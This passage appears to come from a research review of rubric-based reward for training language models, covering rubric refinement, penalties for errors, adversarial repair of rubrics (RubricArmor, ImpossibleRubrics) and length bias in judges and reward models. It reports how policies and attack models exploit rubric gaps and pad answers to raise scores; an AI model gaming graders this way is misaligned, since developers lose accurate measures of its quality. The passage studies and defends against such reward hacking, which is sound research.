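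To break these ties, the team scored a pool of answers from strong models against the current rubric and took the top two. GPT-4.1 then wrote or refined criteria to tell them apart, and the team repeated the process. In one medical example, two answers tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. In medicine, the win rate was 21.7 percent with the initial rubrics. It rose to 26.5 percent after the researchers refined the rubrics using one comparison of very good answers, and to 34.4 percent with four comparisons from a more varied pool. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2 to 49.6 percent. Refining the rubrics delayed overoptimization in longer training but did not prevent it.

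The rubrics still had trouble distinguishing between strong answers. On pairs of such answers, they matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3 percent of the time before refinement and 47.9 percent after, counting ties as mistakes. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the evaluation could miss the same flaws as the rubrics. HealthBench is only a partial check because it uses rubrics too. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy improved from 0.212 to 0.308 on HealthBench while its rubric-free rating on the same prompts fell.

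This method also may not correct the imbalance between rewarding what an answer includes and penalizing what it should leave out. Only 6.6 percent of the refinements in medicine introduced penalties or prohibitions, and comparisons between weaker answers produced more of these than comparisons between very good ones. The imaging criterion is good, but it rewards the policy for mentioning one more thing.

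### Criteria against errors

Adding an absence criterion fixes the bicarbonate example. If "contains no false statement about the treatment" has a weight of 1.0, the total becomes 6.3. The answer with three false statements drops to 5.3 / 6.3, or 0.84, and the accurate answer rises to 6.0 / 6.3, or 0.95.

Under a single all-or-nothing criterion against false statements, an answer with one false statement would lose as many points as an answer with three. Subtracting a fixed amount for each false claim would give the policy a reason to avoid the second and third, but someone would have to choose the amount, and a large penalty could make the policy say too little. With either method, the judge has to find the errors, and a general criterion can't supply the correct version of a claim that nobody anticipated.

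There is little direct evidence that this repair works. Every criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data had a positive weight, and they leave targeted negative criteria to future work. Removing the pitfall criteria from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics did not change the HealthBench score, and in the study of legal drafts, penalties made GPT-5.4's rubric scores less accurate. Adding penalties to existing rubrics may therefore achieve little unless someone first checks that worse answers incur them.

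### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. One of their examples is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks.

RubricArmor has a model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that it has a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria remain. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

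The team tested how accurately the rubrics identified the better answer in pairs with a known preference. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1 percent for rubrics written directly from the prompt, 74.0 percent for those from Zhang and colleagues' method and 77.1 percent for repaired ones. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8 percent when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

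Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by small margins. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 56.7 percent on Arena-Hard when trained on either the repaired rubrics or those from Zhang and colleagues' method, compared with 52.0 percent when trained on the directly written ones. Yang and colleagues say their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect. They did not test whether the trained policies had found new gaps, and the method cannot repair a defect that the confirming judge misses.

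### Questions without a supported answer

Rubrics can be especially misleading when the available evidence can't settle the question. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. For each task, they wrote a certificate specifying which claims an honest answer may include. Another 48 tasks are answerable, so researchers can check whether a rubric rewards refusals too readily.

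One task asks for the probability, as a single percentage, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and gives no such probability. Yet one criterion in a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit for answering 0.0 percent, as if the absence of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer that reasoned this way scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation of why the evidence gives no number scored 36. The rubric has a wrong criterion as well as a gap, so a judge that follows it exactly will reward the wrong answer.

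In the main test, a language model wrote a rubric from the question and evidence without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside an honest one. The attack succeeded if this answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Claude Opus 5 found that it violated the certificate.

Across 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8 percent of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and 26 percent of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with nine other models in between. On 45 hard tasks, which the team chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36 to 98 percent. No attack succeeded against rubrics based on the certificates, so these tasks can be graded. But the certificates contain the same information used to decide whether an attack counted, and an ordinary rubric writer wouldn't have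 that information.

Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 out of 45 for Claude Opus 5, from 19 to 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 30 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons. Chance also plays a part in whether a rubric has an exploitable gap. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, attacks succeeded against some of the rubrics but not others on 27 of the 45 tasks.

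The measured rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues changed only the model that checked for violations, keeping the rubrics, attacks and scores fixed. Out of 45 attacks, 15 counted as successful with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 30 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker also read each rubric before answering. A policy normally can't do that, but it gets many more attempts. The benchmark can therefore identify weak rubrics, but it does not show how often training would exploit them.

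None of the studies of repaired rubrics counted false statements in the policies' open-ended answers before and after training. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the original rubrics and one with the repaired ones, then have experts count the errors and compare the answers without seeing either set of rubrics.

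## Length bias

Length bias means rewarding longer answers more than their content justifies. A longer answer can be better, because it may cover more of what the user needs. Length was one of the first problems researchers noticed in human-feedback training, and it also affected Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy. When judges rated the policy's answers without the rubric, the answers lost more points on conciseness than on any other quality.

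### Separating length from content

A correlation between length and score is not enough to show length bias, because longer answers may also make more useful points. Suppose three answers make two, four and six useful points in 100, 200 and 300 words. A judge that counts only useful points would score them 2, 4 and 6, and those scores would correlate perfectly with length.

To test whether a judge rewards length itself, a researcher has to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same. The judge is rewarding length if padding the two-point answer to 300 words with repetition raises its score, or if condensing the six-point answer to 100 words lowers its score.

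A rubric can also produce needlessly long answers even when the judge passes both tests. If the rubric lists six points and the user needed only two, the judge will correctly score the long answer higher, though its extra content is not worth having. To detect this, someone has to compare the short and long answers without the rubric.

### Length in the early period

The policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained in 2020 learned to write longer summaries, so the team checked how much of the improvement came from length. When they controlled for length, their larger policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65 percent. Length therefore explained perhaps a quarter of the policy's margin above 50 percent.

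The larger reward model in "Learning to summarize from human feedback" favored length more than people did. For the study, people edited summaries to improve them. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF*. In three settings, most of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers. Training with a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary human-feedback training had made over the starting models. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned length biases from the preference data. However, they measured improvement using a language model's preferences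 between answers, and those preferences may also favor length.

### Scalar reward models now

Newer scalar reward models do not all favor long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where a solution can become much longer and remain correct. A Llama model solved each problem 100 times, and the team selected one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version.

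All five reward models showed a significant length effect, but in different directions. The oldest, a DeBERTa model from 2023, did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths. It chose the correct solution much more often when that solution was long, so it was responding to length, not the mathematics. Several newer models favored short solutions and sometimes scored a short wrong one above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

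Some penalty for a 477-word solution to a school problem may be reasonable, since few readers would want it. But a reward model that prefers the wrong answer because it is shorter has a serious fault. Developers who use a scalar reward model today can't assume whether it favors longer or shorter answers, so they need to measure its length bias.

### A judge that favors length

Under a rubric, answers can grow longer because the judge favors longer answers or because the criteria reward additions. Lin's exam-grading study had six model judges grade answers against official rubrics, and it gives some evidence about the first cause.

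Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher. For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. But the two models that wrote the answers had nearly the same average score, despite a large difference in length. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 230 characters per answer and scored 0.875 of full marks, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 520 characters and scored 0.868. At high reasoning effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538. Luna's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 across effort levels, while its answers stayed about the same length.

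Lin concludes that the judges rewarded coverage of the rubric. Length correlates with score because, on any one question, the answer that meets more of the rubric is usually longer. A model does not score higher simply for using more words than another.

This is good evidence against a large length bias, but it can't exclude a small one. The long and short answers came from different models, so a small bonus for length could have hidden a small difference in quality. A padding test on the same answers would settle this. The judges also had the full rubric, including the official answer where one existed, so the result may not hold for judges that have to work out what is correct. No policy was trained on the judges' scores, so there was no optimization pressure toward answers whose length would mislead them.

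Length can have more influence when graders compare whole answers, even if the graders are experts. In the *JudgmentBench* study of legal drafts, the draft with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent draft and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that exceeded the excellent draft's length by about the original difference. For example, if the excellent draft had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300.

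| Excellent draft compared with | Judgements | Wins when it was longer (%) | Wins when it was shorter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate draft | 180 | 74.4 | 42.8 |
| Good draft | 120 | 64.2 | 45.0 |
| Either | 300 | 70.3 | 43.7 |

To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, the team assumed that being longer helps the excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

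win rate when longer = 50 + Q + L

win rate when shorter = 50 + Q − L.

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, or about 66 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 44 to 94 percent.

It may also overstate length bias. The longer versions of the weaker drafts were new texts and may have added useful analysis. However, the size of the length difference seemed to matter little in the original comparisons. Lawyers chose the higher-quality draft 64.0 percent of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7 percent when it was largest. They may have responded to one draft being longer without weighing how much longer it was.

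The test by Yang and colleagues shows that the data used to fit scalar reward models can contain a strong association with length even when the raters are experienced professionals. They reversed the lengths only for comparisons, so the test does not show whether lawyers scoring with rubrics would have resisted the effect.

### Criteria that reward additions

Mahmoud and colleagues report the clearest growth in length under rubrics. Their medical policy's average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 when the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, applied the rubrics, which were mostly presence criteria.

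The researchers measured the length and rubric scores of answers to 500 prompts at eight points in training, then compared each answer with others to the same prompt. For each type of criterion, the table shows how closely an answer's length tracked the share of criteria it met.

| Type of criterion | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 0.42 |
| Makes a specific statement | 0.37 |
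| Lists particular items | 0.32 |
| Mentions a topic | 0.30 |
| Has a certain style or format | 0.11 |
| **All presence criteria** | 0.53 |
| Contains no errors | 0.07 |
| Obeys a constraint | −0.09 |
| **All absence criteria** | −0.01 |

These correlations do not prove that the criteria made answers longer. Answer length and the number of presence criteria met both rose during training, and any two things that rise over time will correlate. Scores on absence criteria hardly changed, so they could not have followed length closely.

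The choice of judge also affected answer length. The table shows how many times longer answers became with each judge, using the same rubrics and training settings.

| Field | GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | gpt-oss-120b (strong judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Science | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The weak judge could produce this result without favoring length itself, because it often credited answers that only touched on the right topic, which gave speculative additions a better chance of earning points. A stronger judge lowers that chance, but additions that meet the criteria still earn points, and answers in medicine still nearly tripled in length. With the weak judge, the experiment's limit of 2,000 tokens may even have restricted the growth. If those answers also started at about 2,100 characters, they ended at about 8,500, which is close to that limit.

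The habit of writing longer answers carried over to HealthBench prompts, though less strongly. Answers from the policy trained with the strong judge grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, about 1.7 times their original length.

Rubrics can also make answers shorter. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 reusable ones. A language model selected the relevant criteria for each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average, and the team used them to train Qwen3 models with GRPO. They focused on tasks that involve health data, such as turning a parent's account of an ear infection into a clinical note.

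| Training reward | Final answer (tokens) | Reasoning before the answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 | 536 |
| Five fixed general criteria | 601 | 503 |
| Physicians' rubrics for each prompt | 425 | 447 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 | 422 |

This counterexample is weaker than it first appears because one of the 29 criteria is that an answer should not be long, redundant or verbose. The training prompts also included the selected criteria, so the policy could be prompted to be brief as well as rewarded for it.

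But that criterion can't be the whole explanation, because answers also became much shorter with the physicians' own rubrics. The type of task probably matters. In the ear-infection example, the original model added examination findings that nobody had reported and treatment advice that was not in the parent's account. Another Health-SCORE criterion forbids invented clinical information, so omitting these additions improves the score. For open-ended medical questions, extra advice is more likely to meet a criterion than to break one.

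The starting models may differ too, and one that already writes long answers has more to cut. The Health-SCORE paper warns that shorter answers do not rule out other shortcuts, such as stock phrases and excessive disclaimers.

### Length controls and their costs

Fein and colleagues correct a scalar reward model after training by removing the part of its internal state that represents length. They take the model's last internal state, a long list of numbers, for many long and short correct solutions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, scaled to have length 1. For a new answer with internal state h, they subtract the part of h that lies along p before the model calculates its score. If the last layer is linear with weights w, the new score is

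r_new = r − (p · h)(w · p).

Suppose w · p is 0.5, and p · h is 4 for a long solution and 2 for a short one. The original model gave the long solution 0.5 × (4 − 2), or 1 point, more than the short one because of its length, and the correction removes that point. If w · p is −0.5, the original model gave the long solution 1 point less, and the same correction restores it. The correction can therefore repair both reward models that favor length and those that penalize it.

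The paper reports that the correction reduced the length effect without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of the RewardBench test. The correction could still hurt performance on other tasks. If the reward model represents thoroughness in nearly the same direction as length, the correction removes some of the model's ability to recognize a thorough answer. Tests on school mathematics are unlikely to reveal this loss, because longer solutions to those problems add little of value. The method also needs a score calculated directly from an internal state, so developers can't apply it in the same way to a judge that writes out its verdicts.

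The simplest way to control length with a rubric is to add a criterion that asks for brevity. Health-SCORE included one with no obvious loss of quality. On held-out health-data tasks, its 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.345 against the physicians' rubrics, compared with 0.321 for a policy trained with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt and 0.278 for one trained with a single general instruction. However, the team did not train a policy without the brevity criterion, so its separate effect on length or quality is unknown.

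A single yes-or-no criterion on brevity is also a weak limit on length. All selected Health-SCORE criteria count equally, so with 11 or 12 of them, failing the brevity criterion lowers the score by about 0.09. Meeting two more presence criteria raises it by about 0.17, so an answer that becomes too long but meets them still scores higher overall. Once an answer has failed the brevity criterion, making it even longer doesn't lower its score further.

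A penalty for every word avoids that problem, but its size is hard to choose. Suppose a policy adds 20-word guesses, each worth 0.01 on average because it might meet a criterion, and can also explain the laboratory value in the bicarbonate rubric in 40 words, which is worth 0.057. A penalty of 0.10 per 100 words deducts 0.02 for each guess and 0.04 for the explanation, so the policy should drop the guesses and keep the explanation. At 0.20 per 100 words, the deduction for the explanation rises to 0.08, and the policy should drop that too. A prompt with other criteria would need a different penalty.

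GRPO's normalization makes length bias harder to correct. When every answer in a group meets the same criteria, the normalization amplifies a difference of a few words, so training strongly favors the shortest answer. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which attempts to remove length bias often overcorrected and made models perform worse.

Developers can instead correct for length when they evaluate a policy. In Rezaei and colleagues' study, this correction erased the AlpacaEval gain from human-written rubrics. Correcting for length prevents a misleading claim of progress, but it doesn't shorten the answers. It can also remove credit for useful content that needed the extra words.

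### Which rubrics will still lengthen answers

The old problem of reward rising with length itself should mostly disappear when a judge checks specific criteria and has a trusted answer to compare with. Lin's results support this for fixed answers, but nobody has run a padding test on such a judge during long training. The problem probably remains when a judge gives one overall impression of an answer or chooses between two, especially if its training data came from people who tended to choose the longer one.

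Rubrics also encourage longer answers when most of their weight is on things to include and there is no penalty for extra material. Longer answers then really do meet more criteria, so a better judge slows the growth in length, but even a judge with no length bias can't stop it.

Length bias is less likely when the criteria cover only what the user needs and the rubric deducts points for unsupported or irrelevant material. If the user has asked for a particular length, a program can check it exactly. Otherwise, a developer can take the policy's longest answers, cut every sentence that meets no criterion, and score them again. If the scores fall, the judge is rewarding length. If the scores stay the same and readers still find the shortened answers too long, the rubric requires too much.
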